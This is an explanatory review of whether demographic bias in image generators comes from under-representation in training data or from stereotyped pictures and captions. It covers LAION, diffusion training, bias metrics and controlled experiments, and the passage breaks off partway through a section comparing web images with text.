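# Under-representation or learned stereotypes: the causes of demographic bias in image generators

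## How image generators learn from captioned pictures

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). When researchers give such a model the same prompt many times and count who appears in the pictures, they often find that some groups of people appear rarely, appear mostly in certain jobs and settings, or look worse than others.

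Researchers disagree about what causes demographic bias in image generators. One explanation is that the training data contain too few pictures of some groups. Another is that the pictures and captions repeat stereotypes, and the captions leave out whatever their writers took for granted. A third is that the generator adds its own skew to any already in the data.

### Captioned pictures from the web

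A generator learns from pictures that are each paired with a piece of text. The best-known public collection of these pairs is LAION, a family of datasets built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) extracted images with alt-text, the text a web author attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. They then scored every pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. They removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion pairs because of low scores, leaving 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text.

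Few of the people who wrote these captions were trying to describe a picture to someone who could not see it. A search of LAION for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset returns a picture captioned "sun snow dog". Other captions are product names or keywords for search engines.

Stable Diffusion, a widely studied open generator, learned from the English part of LAION. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by two of the model's developers, lists the subsets. Later versions trained on pictures that had passed a second filter, an automatic scorer that rated them as attractive. The developers concede that "white and western cultures are often set as the default" in the output, which they attribute to a shortage of material from communities that use other languages.

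LAION has since replaced the dataset with a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs, after investigators found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the original, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts. Such open data is unusual. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *i1* that the developers of many leading models publish the model but do not disclose even the sources and size of its training data. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the training data with the images these models generate.

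### Training on noise

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, and its design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Training takes a finished picture and damages it. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, with an eighth of the original height and width. The training program then mixes random noise into the latent:

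zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

Here z₀ is the clean latent, ε is the noise, and the step number t sets how much of each goes into the mixture. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program squares the difference between the estimate and the true noise, then adjusts the network slightly to reduce that difference. Stable Diffusion v1-1 went through 431,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 2,048 pictures.

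Nothing in this procedure refers to gender or race. But at high noise levels almost none of the picture survives, so to estimate well the network has to rely on the caption and on what pictures with such captions usually look like. If most pictures with "engineer" in the caption show men, an estimate that leans towards a man will have a smaller error on average. In theory, a network that made this error as small as possible would reproduce the proportions of its training pictures exactly. A skew larger than the one in the training pictures would therefore need another cause, such as imperfect learning or the way people sample from the finished model.

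### What the text encoder does

A text encoder turns the caption's words into a list of numerical vectors, which layers called cross-attention feed into the network at several depths. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP. The developers took it already trained and kept it frozen, so training on LAION did not change it.

OpenAI trained CLIP on its own 400 million image-caption pairs, which it never published. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that CLIP links ties, cars and tools with men. A skew in Stable Diffusion's pictures could therefore come, through CLIP, from data that a search of LAION would not find. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), lists the text encoder as the first place where bias can enter, followed by the generating network and the autoencoder. The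 autoencoder's compression may discard details of skin tone or facial structure that were rare in its training pictures.

Newer generators use different components but largely the same principle. Zeng and colleagues describe how developers moved from CLIP to larger text encoders and then to full language models. FLUX.2-klein, for example, uses a frozen Qwen3 language model, according to *ImageTTS* (2026). Most leading systems now train by flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. Smith and colleagues judge that the sources of bias are the same in both designs.

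The captions have changed more. Zeng and colleagues discarded web text for their experiments and had a vision-language model write a paragraph about each of 168 million images. Generators that learn from long captions do worse on short prompts, so the same group uses a language model to expand the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. Both models could add skew, because the captioning model determines whether a paragraph mentions a person's gender or skin colour, and the rewriting model can insert details the user never typed.

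### Drawing a picture, and what the prompt leaves open

To make a new picture, the program starts from a latent of pure random noise. At each of a few dozen steps, the network estimates the noise in the latent and the program removes a portion of it. The autoencoder then expands the result into pixels. A setting called guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. Different starting noise gives a different picture, even for the same prompt.

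Some details of a picture form earlier than others. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 partway through its 28 steps. On details that the prompt had not specified, answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good at step 6 as at step 21, while answers about clothing, hair and colour improved considerably between those steps. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that an early wrong answer does not prove that the detail was still undecided, since the language model may have missed it.

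Some of these unspecified details are demographic. As Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) explain in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, English lets a writer mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss a gender, but a photograph of the scene will normally show a face, a body and clothes, from which viewers will read a gender, an age and a skin colour. A stick figure or a boss seen from behind could avoid this, but hardly anyone who types the prompt wants those. The generator therefore has to supply the missing details, and Hutchinson and colleagues expect it to fall back on correlations in its training data.

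In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network this happens. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", which don't name the attribute under study, and used a classifier to label the images. They then tested how well the activity of each layer predicted the label. Gender was easier to predict after the self-attention layers, where parts of the picture exchange information, than after the cross-attention layers, where the prompt comes in, as one would expect if the prompt doesn't specify gender. Being able to predict gender from a layer's activity is weak evidence that the layer influences it, but altering the activity of a few self-attention layers reduced the paper's measure of gender skew from 0.564 to 0.087.

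A single picture of a male boss is an acceptable response to the prompt. The skew is visible only across many pictures, so Zaleska and colleagues generated 500 for each prompt.

### Three complaints under one name

"Bias" in generated pictures can refer to at least three faults. A group may appear too rarely, as when "a person" nearly always comes out white. A group may appear often enough but in stereotyped roles or settings. A survey by Smith and colleagues cites a study in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned people. Or the generator may draw a group worse, or with less variety, than others. One audit in the same survey found generated people with white torsos and Black limbs.

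These faults can occur separately. A generator could show equal numbers of men and women but put all the women in kitchens, or it could show a group in every kind of role but get their faces wrong each time. Researchers have studied which jobs people are shown in much more than how well they are depicted. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers, 32 of them on gender. Of those 32, 23 dealt with occupations and only two with image quality.

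### Representation bias and association bias

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give exact definitions for the first two faults, which they needed in order to test whether balancing the training data makes CLIP less biased. Representation bias compares how common each group is with a target that somebody has to choose:

representation bias = the largest value, over groups k, of |πₖ − E[sₖ]|

Here sₖ is 1 if a picture shows group k and 0 otherwise, so E[sₖ] is the group's share of the pictures. The target share is πₖ. E[sₖ] is a first-order statistic because it averages only one variable at a time.

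Association bias concerns two variables together, which makes it a second-order statistic. It compares how often a role or trait r occurs inside a group and outside it:

association bias = the largest value, over k and r, of |E[yᵣ | sₖ = 1] − E[yᵣ | sₖ = 0]|

Here yᵣ is 1 if the picture shows the role. Two invented datasets each contain 1,000 pictures, including 100 of engineers, and the target is half men and half women.

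| | Men | Women | Engineers among the men | Engineers among the women | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 800 | 200 | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Dataset B | 500 | 500 | 90 (18%) | 10 (2%) | 0 | 0.16 |

Suppose 80% of the people in dataset A are men, and so are 80% of its engineers, so women are under-represented but gender and engineering are not linked. Dataset B has equal numbers of men and women, but 90% of its engineers are men. A generator that copied either dataset faithfully would draw mostly male engineers, so counting them would not show whether the cause was under-representation or a learned stereotype. Prompting for "a person" would help distinguish the two, because the generator would draw 80% men if it had copied A and about half if it had copied B.

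Neither definition measures how well the generator draws a group. Both use proportions, so a dataset with 100 women among 200 people scores the same as one with 100 million among 200 million, though a generator would have far less to learn from in the smaller one. "Under-representation" can mean a small share or a small absolute number, and a group can have one without the other.

### What to compare the output with

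Researchers measure skew against different baselines. Some use equal shares for every group, while others use real-world statistics. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) generated pictures for 146 occupations and had a captioning model describe them. Among the captions that mentioned a gender, 20% of those for OpenAI's Dall·E 2 described women, compared with 47% in US labour statistics for the same occupations.

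The remaining baseline is the training data. Smith and colleagues cite a comparison in which women made up about 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of the engineers in the training set. The generated share was therefore about 40 percentage points below parity and about 15 points below the training data. The share of women in the data does not explain that 15-point gap.

Only this last comparison helps identify the cause. Generators aren't trained on labour statistics, so their pictures can differ from those statistics simply because photographs on the web do. If the generated share matches the share in the training pictures, the data are enough to explain it. If the generated share is more extreme, something else must have contributed, perhaps the text encoder or a mismatch between the wording of prompts and captions. The comparison can separate the effect of the data from that of the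 generator, but it doesn't show whether the problem in the data is under-representation or stereotypes. The result also depends on which training pictures count as comparable to the prompt.

### Labels taken from appearance

All of these counts require a label for every person in every picture. The people in generated pictures do not exist, so they have no gender or ethnicity of their own, as Luccioni and colleagues point out. Viewers interpret their features as social markers. Even a real person's identity cannot be determined from appearance alone. The studies therefore measure perceived gender and perceived race, meaning the label that a viewer or a classifier would assign.

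The available demographic labels are crude. Zaleska and colleagues sorted faces into male and female, into three age bands, and into white, Black, Asian and Indian, so a face that most viewers would call Latin American had to go into one of the four categories. Only 6 of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed went beyond two genders, and classifiers do badly with transgender people. Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid fixed labels. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named various genders and ethnicities, sorted them into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and checked which clusters the pictures generated for each profession resembled.

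If a classifier labels the generated images, any error it makes more often for one group will look like a skew in the generator. Several studies use CLIP to assign these labels. Early Stable Diffusion models also use CLIP to encode the prompt, so if CLIP associates men with tools, that association could affect the measurement twice, first when the image is generated and again when it is labeled.

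## The case that groups are missing from the data

In June 2020 a programmer released Face Depixelizer, a tool that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one. Someone tried it on a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back a white man's face. The tool used PULSE, a method that searches the possible outputs of a face generator for a sharp face that matches the input at low resolution. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the generator had learned from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 photographs, mainly of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

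The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, documented the argument that followed. Timnit Gebru, an AI fairness researcher, replied that the harms of such systems cannot be reduced to dataset bias, and others pointed out that design choices matter too. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause. He considered it the main one because modern networks learn from raw pixels rather than features that engineers pick by hand. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network every category equally often during training.

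His explanation of demographic bias is still the simplest. If a group is rare in the training pictures, the output can be skewed without any prejudice in the captions or fault in the network.

On this account, missing data causes bias in two ways. First, a group that makes up a small share of the training data is unlikely to appear in the output. If 4% of the training faces are Black, a generator that matches the training proportions draws a Black face about once in 25 attempts, whatever the size of the training set. Second, having few images of a group limits how well the generator can draw it. Forty photographs show a limited range of faces, hairstyles and lighting, so the network either memorises them or fills in the missing details from more common groups. Repeating those photographs a hundred times would raise the group's share but give the network nothing new to learn from.

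### Counting the people in LAION-400M

LAION's datasets come without demographic labels, so researchers have to add them to find out whether groups are missing. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in LAION-400M, the smaller forerunner of LAION-5B. Some links no longer worked, so they had about 376 million image-text pairs, roughly nine tenths of the original.

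An object detector drew a box around each person it found, 277 million in all. Girrbach and colleagues discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels below that size. This left about 200 million people in 108 million pictures. A human checker found no error in 82.5% of 200 sample pictures. In 10% the detector had put a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

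For gender, three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 boxes, on nearly all of which the three models agreed, and used them to train a classifier that labelled the whole dataset. For race, the team first searched the captions for words, such as country names, connected with each of seven categories. The three models then labelled a million pictures per category, and the team kept only the unanimous answers.

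Two people then labelled 648 pictures by hand. On race, their agreement with the classifier averaged 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.654. The classifier therefore did about as well as could be expected, given how often people disagree about perceived race.

Men make up about 42% of the 200 million people in the pictures, and women 35%. About 28% are white, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people appear in only a small fraction of the pictures. Over half of the people have no clear race label, partly because the classifier assigned "unclear" more readily than the human checkers did. Of those with a clear label, more than half are white.

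The imbalance is much larger for race than for gender. Girrbach and colleagues think the surplus of men explains why CLIP treats men as the default, but women are about 45% of the people labeled male or female. A generator that copied this share would draw women almost half the time. For some occupations, generators draw nearly all men, so either the training pictures of those occupations must contain too few women or the cause must lie outside the data.

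If Black people are about a quarter as common as white people, the dataset still shows some 14 million of them, which is enough for a model to learn from, and LAION-5B is more than ten times larger. However, far fewer images show members of a group in a particular role. Girrbach and colleagues could relate the gender counts to Stable Diffusion's output, but their results for race were inconclusive because the roles and traits they tested appeared too rarely with non-white people.

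### Training generators on chosen mixtures

Counting the people in a dataset cannot show that their mixture causes the mixture in the output. A better test is to train the same generator several times and change only the mixture. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* with StyleGAN2-ADA, a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs are an older design than diffusion models. One network produces pictures from random numbers, another learns to tell them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. The generators in this study take no prompt and produce only faces.

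Maluleke and colleagues trained a generator on each of three sets of 12,000 faces from FairFace, a public collection with race labels. The sets were 80%, 50% and 20% Black, and the rest of each set was white. Paid annotators then labelled 1,000 faces from each generator. In every case, the share of Black and white faces in the training set fell within the margin of error of the generated share. The same was true of a generator trained on FFHQ. Annotators labelled 69% of a sample of FFHQ's photographs as white and 4% as Black, which confirms what LeCun had said about the collection.

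The match disappeared when the team used truncation, a sampling shortcut that gives cleaner faces. Truncation moves the numbers that determine each face closer to their average, so the faces look more typical and vary less. With the FFHQ generator, moving them halfway to the average reduced the share of Black faces from 4% to 0%. Developers have a reason to use truncation because annotators preferred strongly truncated faces to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time.

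Truncation is a sampling choice, but it removes whichever group is rare in the training data, so it doesn't favour white faces as such. Maluleke and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on 10,000 generated faces at each of 11 truncation settings, and found that truncation made the output more heavily Black when the training set was 80% Black.

The team also tested quality by showing annotators two faces and asking which was more likely to be fake. They combined 54,000 comparisons into a single ranking of 3,000 faces from the three generators. The table shows what share of the highest-ranked faces of each race came from each generator, adjusted for how many faces of that race each generator produced. If the mixture made no difference, every figure would be about 33%.

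| Highest-ranked faces | White faces, 20% white set | White faces, 50% white set | White faces, 80% white set | Black faces, 20% Black set | Black faces, 50% Black set | Black faces, 80% Black set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0% | 29% | 71% | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| Top 25 | 0% | 38% | 62% | 24% | 19% | 57% |
| Top 50 | 22% | 36% | 42% | 17% | 37% | 45% |
| Top 100 | 26% | 41% | 33% | 31% | 32% | 37% |
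| Top 500 | 33% | 36% | 31% | 32% | 33% | 35% |

Maluleke and colleagues describe the result for Black faces inconsistently. In their introduction they write that quality stayed constant whatever the training mixture, but in their results section they write that the quality of images of a given race rises with its share of the training data. Their figures show that quality rises for Black faces too, though mainly among the best few dozen. Across the top 500 faces, the mixture hardly matters for either race.

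Annotators also ranked white faces above Black ones overall, whichever generator had produced them. To see whether the generators were responsible, the team repeated the test with real photographs. Annotators preferred the white face in 55.2% of 1,700 comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The photographs of Black people may have been technically poorer, or the annotators, whose race was not recorded, may have favoured faces of their own race.

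That preference could account for another of the findings. Annotators slightly preferred whichever generator had trained on more white faces, by 53.9% to 46.1% when they compared the 80% white set with the 20% white set. In 64% of such pairs, the generator trained on more white faces supplies a white face and its rival a Black one. In 4% it is the other way round, and in the remaining 32% both faces are of the same race. If the annotators simply applied their 55.2% preference for real white faces, the expected result would be:

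0.64 × 55.2% + 0.04 × 44.8% + 0.32 × 50% ≈ 53.1%

This is within the margin of error of the observed 53.9%. The comparison between generators is therefore weak evidence that any of them drew Black faces badly. The table is less vulnerable to this problem because it only compares faces of the same race.

In all these experiments the total stayed at 12,000 pictures, so a group with a 20% share had 2,400 and a group with an 80% share had 9,600. The better quality of majority faces could come from either the larger share or the larger number.

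### Changing the number and keeping the shares equal

In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) built training sets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 faces, each half Black and half white, and trained a StyleGAN2-ADA and a diffusion model on each set. They did the same with sets split equally between men and women and with sets split equally among seven age bands.

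The GANs drew about as many Black as white faces at every training-set size. The diffusion models drew more white faces, and the skew was most extreme with 5,000 and 10,000 training pictures. Neither a small share nor a small number of pictures explains this, because Black people made up half of every training set and the skew was worst where the network had the most pictures of them. The diffusion models' gender skew had no consistent direction. When trained on FFHQ photographs, they drew mostly women with 300 or 10,000 training faces, but more men than women with 1,000.

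Perera and Patel measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistical features of generated and real pictures. Lower values are better. These figures are for the sets with equal numbers of Black and white faces.

| Training faces | GAN, white | GAN, Black | Diffusion, white | Diffusion, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 113 | 122 | 63 | 71 |
| 700 | 80 | 79 | 68 | 80 |
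| 1,000 | 69 | 72 | 60 | 68 |
| 5,000 | 28 | 26 | 91 | 106 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 17 | 97 | 89 |

The GAN columns fit the absolute-number mechanism. Quality improves steadily with more training pictures, and at equal numbers neither race's generated faces are consistently worse. Part of the improvement may come from the measure, since FID tends to be higher (worse) when calculated from fewer pictures, and Perera and Patel generated only as many faces as each training set contained.

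The diffusion columns are harder to interpret. The models trained on the smallest sets reproduced some of their training faces almost exactly, which makes the generated and real pictures statistically similar and lowers the FID. Copying did not preserve the balance between groups, because the models copied some faces much more often than others. The high FIDs at 5,000 and 10,000 suggest that these models fitted their data poorly, and their lean towards white faces may be part of the same problem.

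A later experiment makes it less likely that diffusion models generally distort the shares found in their training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models without prompts on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. They compared how often each attribute appeared in real and generated pictures. The average difference was 0.71 percentage points for attributes that are clearly present or absent, and 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees.

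Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the larger figure to the classifier that labelled the pictures. When an attribute comes in degrees, many faces lie close to the classifier's dividing line, so a tiny change in appearance changes many of their labels. A smaller diffusion model shifted the shares more than a large one, and so did BigGAN, a GAN whose pictures were about as good as the large diffusion model's. This reverses the ranking that Perera and Patel found. CelebA has no race labels, so the experiment does not directly retest the lean towards white faces, but it shows that a diffusion model with enough training data can come close to reproducing the shares in that data.

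### How many pictures a model needs

The evidence on absolute numbers is broader for objects and named people than for demographic groups. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 standard test sets and counted how often each appeared in the training data. They counted a picture only if both an image tagger and a search of the caption found the concept. They then compared the counts with performance, including that of 24 text-to-image models that had learned from LAION-Aesthetics, a subset that a scorer had rated as attractive. The relation was roughly

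performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pictures)

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. Each tenfold increase in pictures adds the same amount, b, so going from 100 to 1,000 pictures helps as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. Over two thirds of the concepts were so rare that their counts were almost negligible beside the size of the datasets.

The main measure for image generators was an automatic attractiveness score, which is a poor measure of whether the picture shows the right thing. The trend was also weaker than for image classifiers, and existing human ratings did not follow it consistently. Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran a small human evaluation. They chose 360 public figures whose names occur in LAION-Aesthetics, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "headshot of" followed by each name, and had six volunteers compare the results with real photographs.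 Accuracy again rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the name's count in the dataset.

This relation implies that a group's share of the data and its absolute number of pictures can have very different effects. LAION-400M contains four times as many white as Black people, so a generator that copied the data would draw white people four times as often. If the same trend applied to groups, the difference in quality would be only about six tenths of the gain from a tenfold increase in pictures, because the base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6. For groups with millions of pictures, the share would affect how often the generator draws them more than the number would affect how well it draws them. But a group with only a few hundred pictures might have too few for the model to draw it at all.

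Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, looked for the minimum number of training pictures a model needs to imitate a person's likeness. They took 400 celebrities and 400 politicians with widely varying counts in LAION, generated 1,000 pictures of each with Stable Diffusion, and measured how closely the faces resembled the person's training pictures. They then used a statistical procedure to find the count at which resemblance jumped. The threshold was 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5. It was 527 and 369 in version 2.1, which had a different text encoder and more training data.

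These figures depend on the assumption that every picture of a person is equally useful for training, and Verma and colleagues found exceptions. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but is alone in only six of them, and the model could not reproduce her face. The model may need fewer pictures of politicians than of celebrities because politicians appear alone about twice as often. Counting pictures can therefore overstate how much usable material a model has. The thresholds also apply to single faces. A demographic group contains many different faces, so a model probably needs more pictures to draw the group with realistic variety than to draw one person.

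Later work extends the pattern to other rare subjects. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) broke photographs down into recurring visual features and compared them with the output of four generators. The rarer a feature was in the photographs, the less accurately the generators tended to match its frequency. *CuRe* (2025) compared the number of times cultural artefacts were mentioned in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training captions with people's judgments of the generated pictures. The counts and judgments were only weakly related for art and architecture, which the paper attributes to the very low counts of many items.

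### Groups with almost no pictures

Demographic groups can become very small when attributes combine. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports that in a large collection of chest X-rays, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have between 47 and 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients. When a rare disease is added, there are often none. A developer can show the network the same 47 images more often, but has nothing to repeat when a combination is absent.

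A small group can also be drawn poorly when the training set is small. In *PoGDiff* (2025), researchers fine-tuned text-to-image models on sets with many more pictures of some individuals than others. Existing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, drew the rarer people inaccurately. Developers can also create shortages when they filter their training data. In *LACON* (2026), a model trained on unfiltered pictures, each labelled with a quality score, did better on rare subjects, such as a pastel portrait of an elderly woman, than a model without this method. The researchers attribute the difference to useful pictures that filtering had removed, although their evidence is a set of example images.

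Rarity does not always predict which group is harmed. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, trained face generators with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single picture can influence the network. If groups are hard to learn because they are rare, the technique should harm rare groups most. They measured the harm by training classifiers on the generated faces and testing them on real ones.

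With FairFace and a moderate privacy setting, rarer groups did lose more, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share and its loss. Under a stricter setting the correlation disappeared, but the classifiers performed barely better than chance, which left little room for groups to differ. The CelebA results are a more serious problem for the scarcity explanation, because the classifiers still worked fairly well at the moderate setting and an attribute's frequency was almost unrelated to its loss. Even in FairFace, Latino faces and faces of people in their twenties lost more than 20%, although each made up over 15% of the data. Archbold and colleagues suggest that some attributes are harder to preserve because they depend on small details of the face.

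### From face generators to prompted ones

The controlled experiments used small generators that produce only faces and take no prompts. Stable Diffusion also depends on captions and a separately trained text encoder, so a result from 12,000 cropped faces may not apply to it.

The objection is weak for absolute numbers, since Udandarao and colleagues and Verma and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion and ordinary prompts. The best answer for shares is an accidental experiment described in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The company had built automatic filters to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data. It tested them by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image diffusion model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data.

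For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI then gave more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filters had removed too often, which shrank the change in frequency to about 1% for both words. After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where the bias had appeared.

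The two models differed only in their data, so the loss of pictures caused the change, and the repair supports the same conclusion. But OpenAI published no counts of the generated people, and the size of the effect is puzzling. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at first, cuts of 14% and 6% would leave "woman" with about 48% of the mentions. A drop of two percentage points across the whole dataset can hardly explain a shift from mostly male executives to nearly all male. Perhaps the filters removed far more women from business pictures than from the rest, or perhaps the model exaggerated a small change.

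A prompt changes which part of the training data matters. An unprompted face generator reproduces the proportions of its whole training set, while a prompted one depends mostly on pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. For "a ceo", the relevant figure is therefore the share of women among pictures of executives. If women are scarce only in those pictures, the shortage is also an association bias.

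OpenAI suspected that its filter for sexual content removed more images of women partly because its data showed women more often in sexualised contexts, and that the filter itself might also have been biased. The company made the filters less strict for its next model. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

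## The case that the data carry stereotypes and selective captions

The second explanation of demographic bias holds that the training data contain enough images of most groups, but show them in stereotyped settings or with misleading captions. For example, a dataset can contain millions of images of women and still show very few women running companies.

This explanation consists of two claims. One is that pictures and captions connect some groups with crime, poverty or particular jobs more often than others. The other is that people leave the obvious out of captions, so the captions misrepresent who is in the pictures. Either claim could be true without the other. A set of photographs could be very stereotyped while its captions never mention gender, or it could be balanced while its captions mention gender only when it is surprising.

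### Crime words and the tone of captions

Girrbach and colleagues tested the first claim with the labels they had made for LAION-400M. They compiled 63 crime-related words, from "burglar" and "terrorist" to "phishing" and "parole", and retrieved every picture whose alt-text contained one of them. They dropped pictures in which gender or race was unclear or mixed, then compared each group's share of the rest with its usual share of the dataset:

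relative change = (share among crime-word pictures − usual share) / usual share

A value of +100% means that a group's share doubles, and −50% means that it halves.

| Group | Relative change beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

These figures measure how each group's share changes beside crime words, not which group appears there most often. White people make up more than half of the people with a clear race label, so even after a 22% fall they would account for over 40% of the crime-word pictures. The share of Middle Eastern people triples, but from a very low starting point. Scarcity does not explain the pattern, because East Asian people are much rarer than white people in the dataset and their share also falls by 22%.

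Some of the 63 words, such as "battery", "warrant" and "conviction", also have meanings unrelated to crime, and a caption containing "arrest" may accompany a picture of the police officer. A few ambiguous words cannot explain the gender result, however, because all but one of the 59 words the team examined individually skewed towards men. The exception was "felony". The team did not run this check for race.

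A generator may learn much the same association whether the man in the picture is the thief, the detective or an actor, because training pairs the caption with whatever the picture shows. Only 17% of the pictures with people show both men and women, so a word in the caption usually appears with only one gender.

The team also measured the tone of the alt-text with VADER, a program that scores a text from −1 to 1 based on its positive and negative words. Among captions with a nonzero score, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Captions for Middle Eastern people had the highest negative share of any group, 40%, and the lowest average score, 0.03. Those for white and Southeast Asian people had the highest averages, about 0.11. A trained classifier, which does not rely on a fixed word list, confirmed the difference between men and women.

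The captions of women had a more positive tone, but a hate-speech detector also gave them higher scores than the captions of men, and much of what it flagged was sexual content. The positive tone therefore does not mean that the captions treat women better. The detector was trained on examples of hatred against women and immigrants, so it may have been more sensitive to abuse of women than of men.

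### Topics in the pictures

Alt-text often says little about the person in a picture. Girrbach and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model write a description of each of the 200 million people, and looked for themes in the descriptions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation down into a few recurring features, and matched those features with 2,392 topics from two standard lists. They then measured how strongly each topic was connected with each of 14 groups, one for every combination of two genders and seven race categories:

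PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

This is pointwise mutual information. P(i, t) is the probability that a description concerns both group i and topic t, and P(i) × P(t) is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. A score of zero means no connection, and a positive score means the group and the topic occur together more often than they would by chance.

For Middle Eastern men, the highest scores included Islam (1.57), firearms and weapons (1.40) and military service (1.30). Black men scored highest for basketball (1.46) but also scored 1.04 for assault. The list for Black women included poverty and hunger (0.78), and that for Southeast Asian men included the labour market (0.76). White women's list included beauty pageants (0.80) and flowers (0.72), and white men's included men's health (0.61), ageing (0.58) and management (0.39).

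The team sees the generic topics for white people as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset. But their scores are lower partly because the maximum possible score falls as a group's share of the dataset rises. A group that makes up a quarter of the people in a dataset can appear with a topic at most four times as often as chance would predict, while a group that makes up 1% could appear with it up to 100 times as often.

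The method also produces some odd results. The top topics for Black women include curling, the hoop used in rhythmic gymnastics, and volcanic eruptions. The first two may come from descriptions of curly hair and hoop earrings. If so, the team's summary label for this group, "sports/gymnastics", is a mistake. The team could not explain why volcanic eruptions appeared among the top topics.

Another problem is that a model wrote the descriptions and may have added its own stereotypes. Crime words appeared in only 0.1% to 0.3% of the descriptions, but nearly three times as often for men as for women, and twice as often for Middle Eastern people as for white people. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the pictures and how much from the model. The crime-word and sentiment results from the original alt-text are better evidence, because people had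 published those captions with the pictures.

### Pictures compared with text and employment

Evidence from outside LAION suggests that pictures on the web are more stereotyped than the text around them. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "nurse", "banker" and "neighbour". Three people labelled the gender of each face, and the team used the majority label. The team then scored each word from −1 (all the faces are women's) to 1 (all are men's).

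For text, they used a model that represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in Google News articles. They measured how close each category was to words for men and to words for women, and rescaled the results to the same −1 to 1 scale. They could do this for 2,986 of the categories.

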